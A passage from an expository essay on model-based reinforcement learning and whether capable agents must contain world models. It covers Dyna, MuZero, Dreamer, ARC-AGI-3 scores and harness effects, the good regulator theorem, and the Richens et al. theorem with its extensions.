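| 10,000 | 1,730 | 274 | 920 |
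| 100,000 | 17,200 | 1,860 | 1,150 |
| 1,000,000 | 172,000 | 17,700 | 1,380 |

A robot that fixes on the wrong choice keeps losing 1 per delivery, so average regret eventually grows in proportion to time. With the bonus, regret grows only with the logarithm of time. The bonus leads to more regret at first, however, and a robot with only a thousand deliveries to make would do better to run 100 trials and then settle on one option.

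For problems with many states, Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer gave a well-known analysis in 2010. Their algorithm, UCRL2, considers every transition function that fits the counts to within a margin, picks the one that promises the highest reward, and follows the best policy for it until enough new data have come in. Apart from a logarithmic factor, its regret after T steps is at most of the order of

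D S √(A T)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Since T is under a square root, an agent that runs 100 times as long has a bound only 10 times as large, and its average loss per step falls towards zero.

D is the diameter of the problem. The quickest policy for getting from one state to another takes some average number of steps, and the diameter is the largest such average over all pairs of states. The guarantee therefore holds only if the agent can reach every state from every other. In the irreversible bridge problem, no action leads out of the river, so D is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee. The bonus would still send the robot onto the bridge on its first deliveries, because untried actions get the highest rating.

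### Dyna

Real experience is often slow and expensive, while computation is cheap. Around 1990 Richard Sutton proposed an architecture called Dyna, which uses a learned model to get more out of each real step. In its simplest form the agent repeats four steps:

1. It takes an action in the real environment and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It uses this outcome to update the value of the action, just as a model-free learner would.
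3. It adds the outcome to its model.
4. It picks a state and an action that it has tried before, gets an outcome from the model, and updates the value as if that outcome had really occurred. It does this several times before acting again.

The benefit is largest when a reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. If the courier's road passes ten junctions and the robot receives its reward of 6 only at the end, plain Q-learning takes eleven trips for the reward to affect the value of setting out from the depot. It adjusts the value of each action towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the first trip changes only the value at the last junction, the second trip also changes the value at the junction before that, and so on. With enough simulated steps after the first trip, Dyna can pass the value back to the depot before the second.

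Simulated practice adds no information about the world, because the simulated crossings follow the robot's own tally, whatever the real p is. Dyna uses its data more thoroughly, but the data still have to come from the real world.

The model in Dyna can be very simple. Many model-free programs keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that they sample at random for further training. Moerland and colleagues regard such a buffer as a kind of table model, and they see little difference between model-free and model-based methods in this respect.

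### Planning at the moment of choice or in the background

Dyna plans in the background. It keeps improving its stored values for many states, so when it has to act, it only looks up the best action. Monte Carlo tree search plans when it has to act, and only for the current state. A courier that plans in the background has settled on a route before the parcel arrives. If an inspector calls to say that the bridge has just been repaired, a courier that plans when it has to act can use the new p immediately, but one that plans in the background must first revise its stored values.

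In *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2022) trace the two styles of planning to different assumptions. Researchers developed decision-time planning, which happens when the agent must choose, mainly for board games, where the rules are known exactly and there is time to think. They developed background planning for unknown environments where the agent must respond quickly. Learned models made it possible to use both styles on the same problems.

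Alver and Precup compared background planning with planning at the moment of choice, using theoretical arguments and small experiments. In the classical versions, background planning did better. In modern versions, planning at the moment of choice did as well or better, both during learning and when the agent had to transfer what it had learned to a new task. One of several reasons they give is that modern versions of planning at the moment of choice update their stored values from real experience only, so errors in the model can spoil a single decision without getting into those values. The experiments were meant as illustrations, so they are weak evidence about large systems.

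### MuZero's three functions

AlphaZero needed the exact rules of its games to run its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, presented MuZero, a program that runs nearly the same search on a model it has learned. The model consists of three neural networks:

- The representation function turns past observations, such as recent board positions or video frames, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
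- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy (a probability for each action) and a value.

To look ahead, MuZero applies the representation function once, to the real situation. It then applies the dynamics function once for each imagined move and uses the prediction function to evaluate where each move leads.

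For training, the program takes a stretch of a recorded game and runs the dynamics function through the next five actions actually played. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the reward received, the predicted policy with the choices of the search at that point, and the predicted value with the final result of the game. For Atari video games, which are much longer, the value target is the reward over the next several steps plus an estimate of the rest. The program adjusts all three networks together to reduce the errors.

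MuZero's hidden state does not have to resemble a chessboard, and no part of the program has to reconstruct the board from it. Earlier learned models often tried to predict every pixel of the next frame, so they used most of their capacity on details such as moving backgrounds. MuZero can leave out such details because its search chooses moves by their prior probabilities and average results, and calculates those results from predicted rewards and values. If these predictions are right for every sequence of actions, the search will choose as well as it would with the true rules. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent. A value-equivalent model of the courier's problem would have to predict the average reward from the bridge correctly, but it could ignore the colour of the river.

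A model of this kind is tied to the reward it was trained on. If the courier's owner started paying for photographs of passing boats, a model that had learned to ignore boats would not help. The original MuZero also had a deterministic dynamics function, which returned one next state for each action. It could represent a risky crossing by its average value, but could not plan separately for success and failure. Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance events to later work.

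### Learned rules against given rules

MuZero and AlphaZero share so much of their design that matches between them come closer than most comparisons to isolating the effect of learning the rules instead of being given them. Both programs used 800 simulations per move. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although it used a smaller network for each position, with 16 blocks of layers instead of 20.

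The learned model also worked well in searches much longer than those used in training, which took about a tenth of a second per move. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero and AlphaZero up to ten seconds per move in Go, MuZero still matched AlphaZero, which used a perfect simulator, even though small errors in MuZero's learned rules could have accumulated over a search a hundred times as long.

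In Atari games, where the search had no exact rules to use, longer searches helped much less. Performance rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move and then levelled off. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may have been because the model was less accurate. MuZero's median score across 57 games was still 2,041% of a human tester's. R2D2, the best earlier model-free program, scored 1,921% with nearly twice as many frames of play. A version of MuZero that reused old games more scored 731% on only 200 million frames, compared with 431% for the best model-free program on the same number.

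MuZero received some information about the rules, although its inventors describe it as having no knowledge of them. The program was given a list of the legal moves at the current position, but inside the search it had to rely on its own predictions. It also received the position as an encoded board, the set of moves possible in the game, and the result of each game. The software in which it played its training games enforced the rules on every move, but the search had no rulebook. The search could continue past checkmate, so MuZero had to learn from its games that nothing happens after the end.

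The comparison therefore supports only the claim that a learned model can serve as well as exact rules when the game is deterministic, the whole position is visible, and the agent can practice extensively with almost no consequences for losing. For each board game, MuZero trained on a million batches of 2,048 positions, about two billion in all, and losing a game did no harm. A courier that pays for each lost parcel can't collect data on that scale.

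### Learning inside the model's predictions

A learned model can also generate simulated experience that improves a policy, which Zhu distinguishes from using the model to plan at the time of action. The best-known programs that learn from simulated experience are the Dreamer series, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019. They follow the same idea as Dyna, but with neural networks and images instead of tables.

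Dreamer encodes each image from the environment as a compact state, and trains a network to predict how that state changes with each action and what reward follows. In versions up to the third, it also learns to rebuild the image from the compact state, which MuZero does not do. Dreamer then uses this model to simulate sequences of about fifteen steps, starting from states that occurred in real play. One network, the actor, chooses the actions in these sequences, and another, the critic, estimates the reward that would follow after the sequence ends. Dreamer trains both on the simulated sequences. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions without any search. Dreamer adds the new experience to its stored data, updates the model, and trains the actor and critic again.

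DreamerV3 (2023) learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It also learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes many steps such as gathering wood and making tools, without examples of human play. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned its model from recordings of people playing Minecraft, rather than from its own play as earlier versions had, and then trained its policy entirely inside the model. It obtained diamonds without practising in the game itself, though only in a small share of its attempts.

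Programmers usually write the rules for using a model, such as tree search or fifteen-step practice. In *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023), the agent learns these rules too. Before each real action, it typically takes 19 imagined ones in its learned model, and at each of these it can continue the current line or go back to the start and try another. It earns reward only for real actions. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, it solved 94.5% of the levels after 50 million frames, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the model. The agent with the model also did far more computation before each move. Extra computation is part of planning, but it makes the comparison less even.

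### ARC-AGI-3, a test without instructions

MuZero and Dreamer each spend a long time learning one environment, but people often work out a new game in a few minutes. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests this ability with small video games that the foundation's studio designed to be unlike existing ones. The agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo its last move. Nobody tells it the rules or the aim, so it has to find out what its actions do, guess what counts as winning, and then win, over a series of levels that combine more and more of the game's rules.

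The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely only on ideas the foundation considers common to all people, such as that objects persist, collide and fall, and that some objects pursue goals. The first level is an easy tutorial. On later levels, random play should almost never succeed. There are 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones, and the foundation evaluates leading models on 55 of the private games.

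To set the human baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games they had never seen. About ten people attempted each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person solves them all. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

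An agent's score for a level is the square of the ratio of human actions to its own. If the human number is 10, an agent that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. Later levels count for more. To save money, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number, since it could score at most 4% on the level. Only actions in the game count, not thinking, so the score measures how much experience an agent needs.

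When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised April figures. Entries to a preview contest the year before had done better on a few hidden games, but mostly through organised trial and error. The winner, which scored 12.58%, trained a network to predict which actions would change the picture, and tried those. The runner-up built a graph of the frames it had seen and the actions that linked them. That graph is a transition table like the courier's tally, and it has the same weakness, since it contains nothing about frames the agent hasn't reached.

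### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes the game's frames to the model, returns the model's actions to the game, and controls what the model retains from earlier turns. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long sessions so that earlier work stays available.

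| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored higher on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness at full effort. An agent that learns the rules of a game over hundreds of turns has to keep what it has learned, and on the Standard harness that depends on how well it takes notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar change when the company switched on the same kinds of memory for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

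Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with other companies' models, because the Standard harness runs every model the same way. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises widespread reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's gain over Sol on that harness is still very large.

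A later Brazilian news report, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (November 2026), describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model to reach 100%. That would be a gain over the earlier Astra of 0.1 points on the Provider Adapter but 37.3 points on the Standard harness, so the figure means little without the name of the harness.

### Model building or only success?

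The ARC-AGI-3 score measures actions and completed levels, not whether the agent can predict anything. A high score makes blind search very unlikely. On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. But an agent could also be quick because a game resembles others from its training and the habits it learned there happen to work.

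The foundation believes that leading models had been trained on a lot of material resembling its two earlier tests. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the private games different from the public ones. This makes memorised solutions less likely, but models may still have trained on similar games built by other people.

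Astra's notes are better evidence of model building than its score. They listed where objects were, which points on the screen operated which mechanism, and what sequence of changes would reach the goal. A note that clicking a certain point rotates a part describes a piece of the transition function, which Astra had to learn by playing. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to represent combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what appeared on the screen. Those programs are an explicit internal model that Astra was checking against experience. ARC Prize warns that this trial measures Astra and its tools together, and that its human testers had no such tools.

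There is good evidence that Astra built models in some of these games, but it comes from selected examples. The notes alone don't prove that Astra's choices depended on them. Researchers could test this directly by asking the agent to predict the result of an action it had not yet tried, or by altering a rule in its notes and seeing whether its play changed to match. The prediction test would also help with agents that perform well but leave no readable notes.

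The games are also simpler than the courier's problem in one respect. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. In a deterministic game, an agent can learn what a button does in a given situation by pressing it once, whereas the courier learns very little about p from a single crossing of the bridge.

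## Whether an agent with no explicit model still has one

Many agents learn to act well without keeping notes, counts or any other model that someone could query. A courier robot might cross the bridge when that is the better choice and take the road otherwise, even though its program stores no value for p. Whether such a robot contains a model depends on what counts as a model and on how much the robot can do. An agent that does only one task well may need very little information about its environment, but theorists have proved that competence at a wide enough range of goals requires as much information as a model contains.

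### Q-learning

Model-free learning means learning values or a policy directly from experience, without estimating the transition function. The best-known method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps one number, Q(s, a), for each state and action. This is an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-rated actions from then on. After each real step, the agent makes the update

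Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward it received, s′ is the state it reached, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket contains the difference between the value that this step suggests and the old estimate, and the update moves the estimate a fraction α of the way.

Suppose the robot faces the recoverable bridge with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and values both routes at 50. A crossing succeeds and earns 10. The bracketed term is 10 + 0.9 × 50 − 50 = 5, so the bridge's value rises to 50.5. If the next crossing fails, the bracketed term is 0 + 0.9 × 50.5 − 50.5 = −5.05, and the value falls to just under 50. The robot keeps no record of either crossing. The Bellman equation needs the probabilities of all possible next states to average over them, whereas Q-learning uses only the next state that occurred and averages through many small updates.

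If p is 0.7 and the robot practises for long enough with a shrinking learning rate, the bridge's value settles at 70 and the road's at 69. The difference between them is always 10p − 6, so anyone who knows the rewards can work out from these values that p = (1 + 6) / 10 = 0.7, even though the robot has never estimated p. Someone who saw only that the robot prefers the bridge could conclude only that p is probably above 0.6.

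### Brooks's case against models

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. An agent that can look at the world whenever it needs to has little use for a stored copy, which may be incomplete or out of date. Brooks and his colleagues built mobile robots from layers of simple reactions, each connecting sensing to action. A courier robot built this way would not estimate p. It would drive up to the bridge, test the first plank and turn back if the plank gave way. If workmen repaired the bridge overnight, this robot would respond at once, while a robot that relied on a tally of old crossings would be misled.

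Brooks's argument is strongest when the agent can sense whatever matters and still change its mind. It is weaker when the consequences come later. An agent crossing a bridge, for example, can't tell by testing the first plank whether one in the middle will break. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) write that model-free agents able to handle many tasks have largely supported Brooks's view. They also point to growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models. Both can be true because Brooks was right that designers need not build in a model, but one may form during training anyway.

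### The good regulator theorem

The opposite claim is older and appears in the title of a 1970 paper by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. They used "model" to mean something that behaves like a simplified copy of the system.

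Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't prove the claim in their paper's title. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", which leaves out some good ones. Richens and colleagues object to the conclusion even for the regulators it covers. In their reading, the theorem shows that a regulator which makes outcomes as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way, and Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed set of responses as a model. But those responses could be the same in every state. A courier that always takes the road satisfies this condition, and it may have no information about the bridge.

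In August 2025, Virgo and colleagues proved a version of the good regulator theorem that covers every good regulator, using a different definition of a model. They call a regulator good if there is some set of acceptable joint states of the regulator and its environment that the two never leave once inside. An observer can interpret the internal states of any such regulator as beliefs about the environment that change consistently as the regulator acts and receives signals.

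For example, suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19, so the system cycles through four states: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. After one step of heating from 19 or 20, the room must be at 20 or 21. If the thermostat then detects 21, it switches to "off", which is consistent with the belief that the room is at 20 or 21.

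The required model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and counts as a good regulator if the door stays open. An observer can credit it with the belief that everything is still as it should be, but this belief never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. The interpretation also depends on the observer, who chooses what to treat as the agent and what it is supposed to achieve. Conant and Ashby concluded that designers might as well start by building a model. The new theorem does not support that advice, because a designer can make a regulator such as a doorstop without first building a model.

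The more exact internal model principle of control theory states that, under suitable conditions, a controller that completely cancels a given class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) notes that the classical result holds for linear systems with fixed parameters and that nonlinear versions need further assumptions.

Ruffini proposes a definition that does not depend on linearity, in which a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program allows a shorter description of the world than would otherwise be possible. Suppose the record of the world's behaviour can be described in Δ fewer bits when the regulator is on. Ruffini proves that a regulator and a world that share much less than Δ bits of information are then unlikely to have produced the record. Each bit short of Δ roughly halves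 the upper limit on the probability that they did. The proof assumes that shorter programs are more probable in advance, and no algorithm can compute the shortest descriptions in general. The proof also shows only that the regulator and the world share information, not that the regulator has a model that predicts what each action will do.

### The premises of the 2025 theorem

Richens and colleagues require more of an agent than the good regulator theorem does, because their agent must succeed at many different goals in the same world. This lets them prove that the agent contains a model in the usual sense, an estimate of the transition function. The proof relies on assumptions about the world, the goals and the agent.

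The world has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The recoverable courier problem meets these conditions if "parcel delivered" and "parcel lost" count as separate states from which the robot returns to the depot. The irreversible version doesn't, because no action leads out of the river.

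A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there. The agent may have to do so now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can be arranged in a fixed sequence, and the depth n is the number of goals in it. Goals can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that succeeds if it either carries out a repair step by step or finds an engineer and tells her about the fault.

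The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. If its failure rate is δ, its probability of success at every goal of depth n or less must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable. With δ = 0.25, for instance, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time at a goal where the best policy succeeds 80% of the time. This definition doesn't depend on how the agent works or how it was trained.

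### Recovering a probability from either-or goals

The proof is a procedure for questioning the agent. To find p, an observer gives the courier a goal with two alternatives:

- take the road first, then cross the bridge ten times with at most k successes
- take the bridge first, then cross it ten times with more than k successes

The first trip only signals which alternative the robot has chosen, and doesn't count towards the ten. The robot can't otherwise influence the number of successes, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative. The probabilities at p = 0.7 are as follows.

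| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than k |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most k |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k |

A perfect agent changes its choice at k = 7, the median number of successes, so the observer estimates p at about 7/10. Any p between about 0.65 and 0.74 would lead to the same choices. More crossings narrow this range. The observer needs to see only the robot's first move for each k, not the crossings themselves. The observer recovers the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

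An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly wrong number. With a failure rate of 0.4, it can choose "more than 7", because that option's 0.38 chance of success is over 60% of the alternative's 0.62. It can't choose "more than 8", because 0.15 is below 60% of 0.85. It therefore switches at 7 or 8, which makes the observer's estimate a little less precise.

### The error bound

Let P be the true probability of a transition and P̂ the observer's estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that

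|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with ten crossings has a depth of 21, because each crossing involves two simple goals (starting across the bridge, then getting a certain outcome) and the signal adds one. A goal of depth 101 therefore has 50 crossings. For an agent that always matches the best policy at this depth, the error for a transition of probability 0.5 is at most √(0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.07.

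If an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 guarantees only a tenth of the best achievable success, but does so for goals up to depth 1,001, the error bound is again 0.07. For any failure rate below 1, the error approaches zero as the depth grows. An agent that can achieve very long sequences of goals must therefore contain an accurate model, even if it often fails.

For rare transitions, the error bound can exceed the probability itself. If the probability is 0.01, the same perfect agent at depth 101 has a bound of √(0.0198 / 100) ≈ 0.014. Suppose each of the courier robot's crossings has a 1% chance of ending in a collision with a boat. Fifty crossings will then pass without a collision 60% of the time, so the robot should choose "no collisions" over "at least one". It would make the same choice if collisions were impossible or had any probability below about 1.4%. These cases can't be told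 apart from its choices at this depth, and it can be perfect at all these goals without having learned that collisions occur. The agent would have to be competent up to a depth of nearly 800 to bring the bound down to 0.005.

### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

The bound is uninformative at depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove separately that even if an agent is perfect at every goal it must achieve on the very next step, its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities, so no other method of inferring them from those choices would do better.

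Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired state, but not how likely that action is to succeed. If the goal is only to deliver the next parcel, the robot should take the road whether p is 0.1 or 0.9. More generally, if all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, so the agent's choices cannot rule out such a world, whatever its probabilities.

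This result depends on the goals the theorem allows. Suppose the owner varied the road's fee and asked the robot to earn as much as possible on one delivery. A competent robot would switch to the road when the fee rose above 10p, so single deliveries would be enough to find p. The theorem has no known quantity like the fee to compare the bridge with, so repeated crossings provide the comparison instead.

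### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in a given state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents at each of several training lengths, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and then tried to recover the transition function from the agents' choices. They used a simpler form of question, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes of one length and a run of failures of another. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

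| Maximum depth setting | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition on failures, and the bound guaranteed nothing. The method still worked because the agents' average failure rate was low. Raising the setting above 50 barely changed the error, but more training reduced it a lot, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents themselves.

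However, each of these agents had built an explicit model from its training steps and planned with it, although the recovery method had access only to the resulting choices. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but not that a model-free agent forms one.

### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. He first lets the agent choose at random. The failure rate must then be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always achieves at least half the best possible success, and a coin toss contains no information about the bridge. Below that limit, the observer checks which alternative the agent chooses more often. The guarantee is weaker than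 for a deterministic agent. For a probability of 0.5, 50 crossings and no failures, the error bound is 0.11, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent. It rises to 0.18 when the failure rate is 0.4.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. An either-or goal about 50 crossings covers 2⁵⁰ different sequences of successes and failures, and it is hard to imagine giving such a goal to a real agent. His version compares just two sequences, as in the experiment. At p = 0.7, three successes in a row have a probability of 0.343, one failure 0.3, and four successes in a row 0.240. A perfect robot therefore prefers three successes to one failure, and one failure to four successes. These two choices show that p is between 0.68 and 0.72. For deterministic agents with failure rates below 1/2, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the original bound.

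His second extension covers agents that see only part of the state, or even none of it. It works because the goals still refer to the true states. A blind robot that moves at random will eventually make its ten crossings, and it can achieve its goal without ever finding out. Because the goals have no deadline, moving at random works as well as any other way of getting there. The only real decision is the first move, and making it well requires knowing p, even though a robot with no sensors could hardly learn anything about a bridge.

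If the goals refer instead to what the agent observes, the conclusion fails. Cifuentes notes that an agent to which all states look the same can achieve such goals perfectly without knowing anything about the world. He leaves open how much an observer could recover in less extreme cases, and warns that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. These qualifications matter as much as the extension, because real agents usually have deadlines and generally learn from what they can observe.

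### Agents that do not know which world they are in

The theorem also assumes one fixed world, but a courier firm may send the same robot to many cities. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that have to work out from experience which environment they are in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a different memory in each environment when it reaches that state.

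Suppose the bridge holds with probability 0.9 in one city and 0.3 in another, and the two depots look alike. The robot has watched some traffic and now has to make one delivery. The road is worth 6 in both cities, while the bridge is worth 9 in the first and 3 in the second. Choosing at random loses 1.5 on average in each city, and a robot with no memory of the traffic can't do better than that in both. If the robot loses less than 1.5 in both, its memory must differ between them.

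The memory need not contain p, since a single bit for "good bridge" or "bad bridge" would be enough. Yamin and colleagues show that an observer can decode the transition probabilities near the agent's present state only if the memory also allows accurate predictions of value for a range of additional goals that test what each action does next. As in the result of Richens and colleagues, the more goals an agent can handle, the more of the transition function it must contain.

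### How well the premises fit real agents

Few real agents come close to meeting the theorem's conditions. An agent with one job, such as playing chess, has only one goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Real environments also violate the conditions, because they change and some mistakes in them are permanent. If a failed crossing permanently disables the robot, an observer can't set it a goal of seven successes in ten crossings, because it may never make the tenth.

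General-purpose agents that follow instructions are a better match, since people give them long sequences of varied goals. But the guarantee has to hold for the worst goal in the set, and even the agents in the small artificial world failed some goals completely. The observation that low average failure was enough comes from that one experiment. The proof requires less than the theorem assumes, because it uses only a small family of either-or goals for each transition, not every goal of depth n. However, an agent could be competent at most practical tasks and still handle these artificial goals badly.

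The theorem is therefore best read as a statement about a limit. As an agent's range of goals and its reliability grow, the agent can less easily do without the information in a transition function. The theorem doesn't quantify how much of that information any present system contains.

### Having a model and using one

Even where the premises hold, it is debatable whether the agent has a model in any further sense. Suppose an engineer who knows p works out the right answer to every either-or goal about the bridge and stores the answers in a table. The robot looks up each answer and acts on it. An observer can recover p from the robot's choices, but the robot never uses p. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains the information, but they do not claim the agent plans with it or knows it.

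A table of answers is implausible for a general agent. Cifuentes points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no machine could store an answer to each. An agent that handles them all has to compute its answers from something much smaller, and the transition function is an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect general agents to use a model, but it depends on storage limits, which the theorem does not consider.

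The result also depends on what the observer assumes about the agent. If the agent is competent, the estimate is close to the true transition function. If the observer instead assumes that the agent acts almost perfectly by its own model, right or wrong, the same procedure recovers that model. For a robot that trusts an inspector's figure of 0.95, it would return about 0.95 even if the true p were 0.7. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so its result can't be evidence that the agent has one.

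A model recovered from behaviour may also fail to predict what the agent will do once its environment changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical system that has correctly learned that treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. The patients then start taking a second drug that changes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit everything the system has done and seen so far, but under the first, B now works for 80% and A for 20%, while under the second, A works for 80% and B for 40%. An observer who has only the system's past behaviour can't tell which model it has, or which treatment it will choose.

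This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which shows how to recover the world's responses to the agent's own actions as long as nothing else interferes. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same one, because the agent must also know which variables cause which.

### Evidence from inside trained networks

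Researchers can also look for a model inside an agent, usually by probing. They record a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) and train a simpler program, called a probe, to predict some fact about the environment from them. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that fact. To test whether the network uses it, the researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

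The best-known example is *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. Using probes on the network's activations, they could identify which squares were occupied and by whom, much more accurately than with an untrained network. When they altered the activations to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board.

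This is evidence of a model of the state, which is less than a transition function. A network may represent where the pieces are without representing what each move would do to them. Richens and colleagues add that a probe must itself be trained, so it can be unclear whether the network held the information in a usable form or the probe computed part of it. Their procedure avoids this problem because it uses only the agent's choices. But a probe can find knowledge that an agent has and fails to act on, for example because it plans badly.

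In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by model-free training. Their probes could predict from its activations where the agent would later move and in which direction it would push each box. The researchers could also make the agent follow a different plan by changing these activations. This is good evidence that this model-free agent represents the future effects of its actions and uses them to choose. The result may not carry over to other designs, because this network could do several rounds of computation before each move, which may have helped.

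For language models the evidence is mixed. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that simple probes could estimate the locations of places and the dates of events from a model's activations. These facts describe the world but not how it responds to actions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chose a rhyming word before writing the line that would end with it. When they suppressed that word or inserted another, the model usually wrote a different line that led to the new ending. The model was therefore planning ahead, but it was planning its own text, not the behaviour of an outside environment.

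Other studies found networks that performed well without a coherent model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in New York. It gave valid directions nearly all the time, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that do not exist, and it did much worse when it had to take detours. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of planets. Its predictions were accurate, but when the researchers adapted it to estimate the forces on the planets, its estimates did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

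These failures are consistent with the theorem. The taxi network was good at a narrow set of tasks and poor at slightly different ones, so it lacked the general competence that would imply a model. But the failures show that accurate predictions in familiar conditions are weak evidence of a model. The accurate predictions of the Qwen Team's agent are direct evidence of knowledge about dynamics, but they don't show how much the agent's choices depended on that knowledge.

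### When no accurate model can be learned

The theorem also implies that an agent that cannot get an accurate model of its environment cannot be reliably competent at all goals of a certain depth. This holds however clever the agent is and whatever method it uses.

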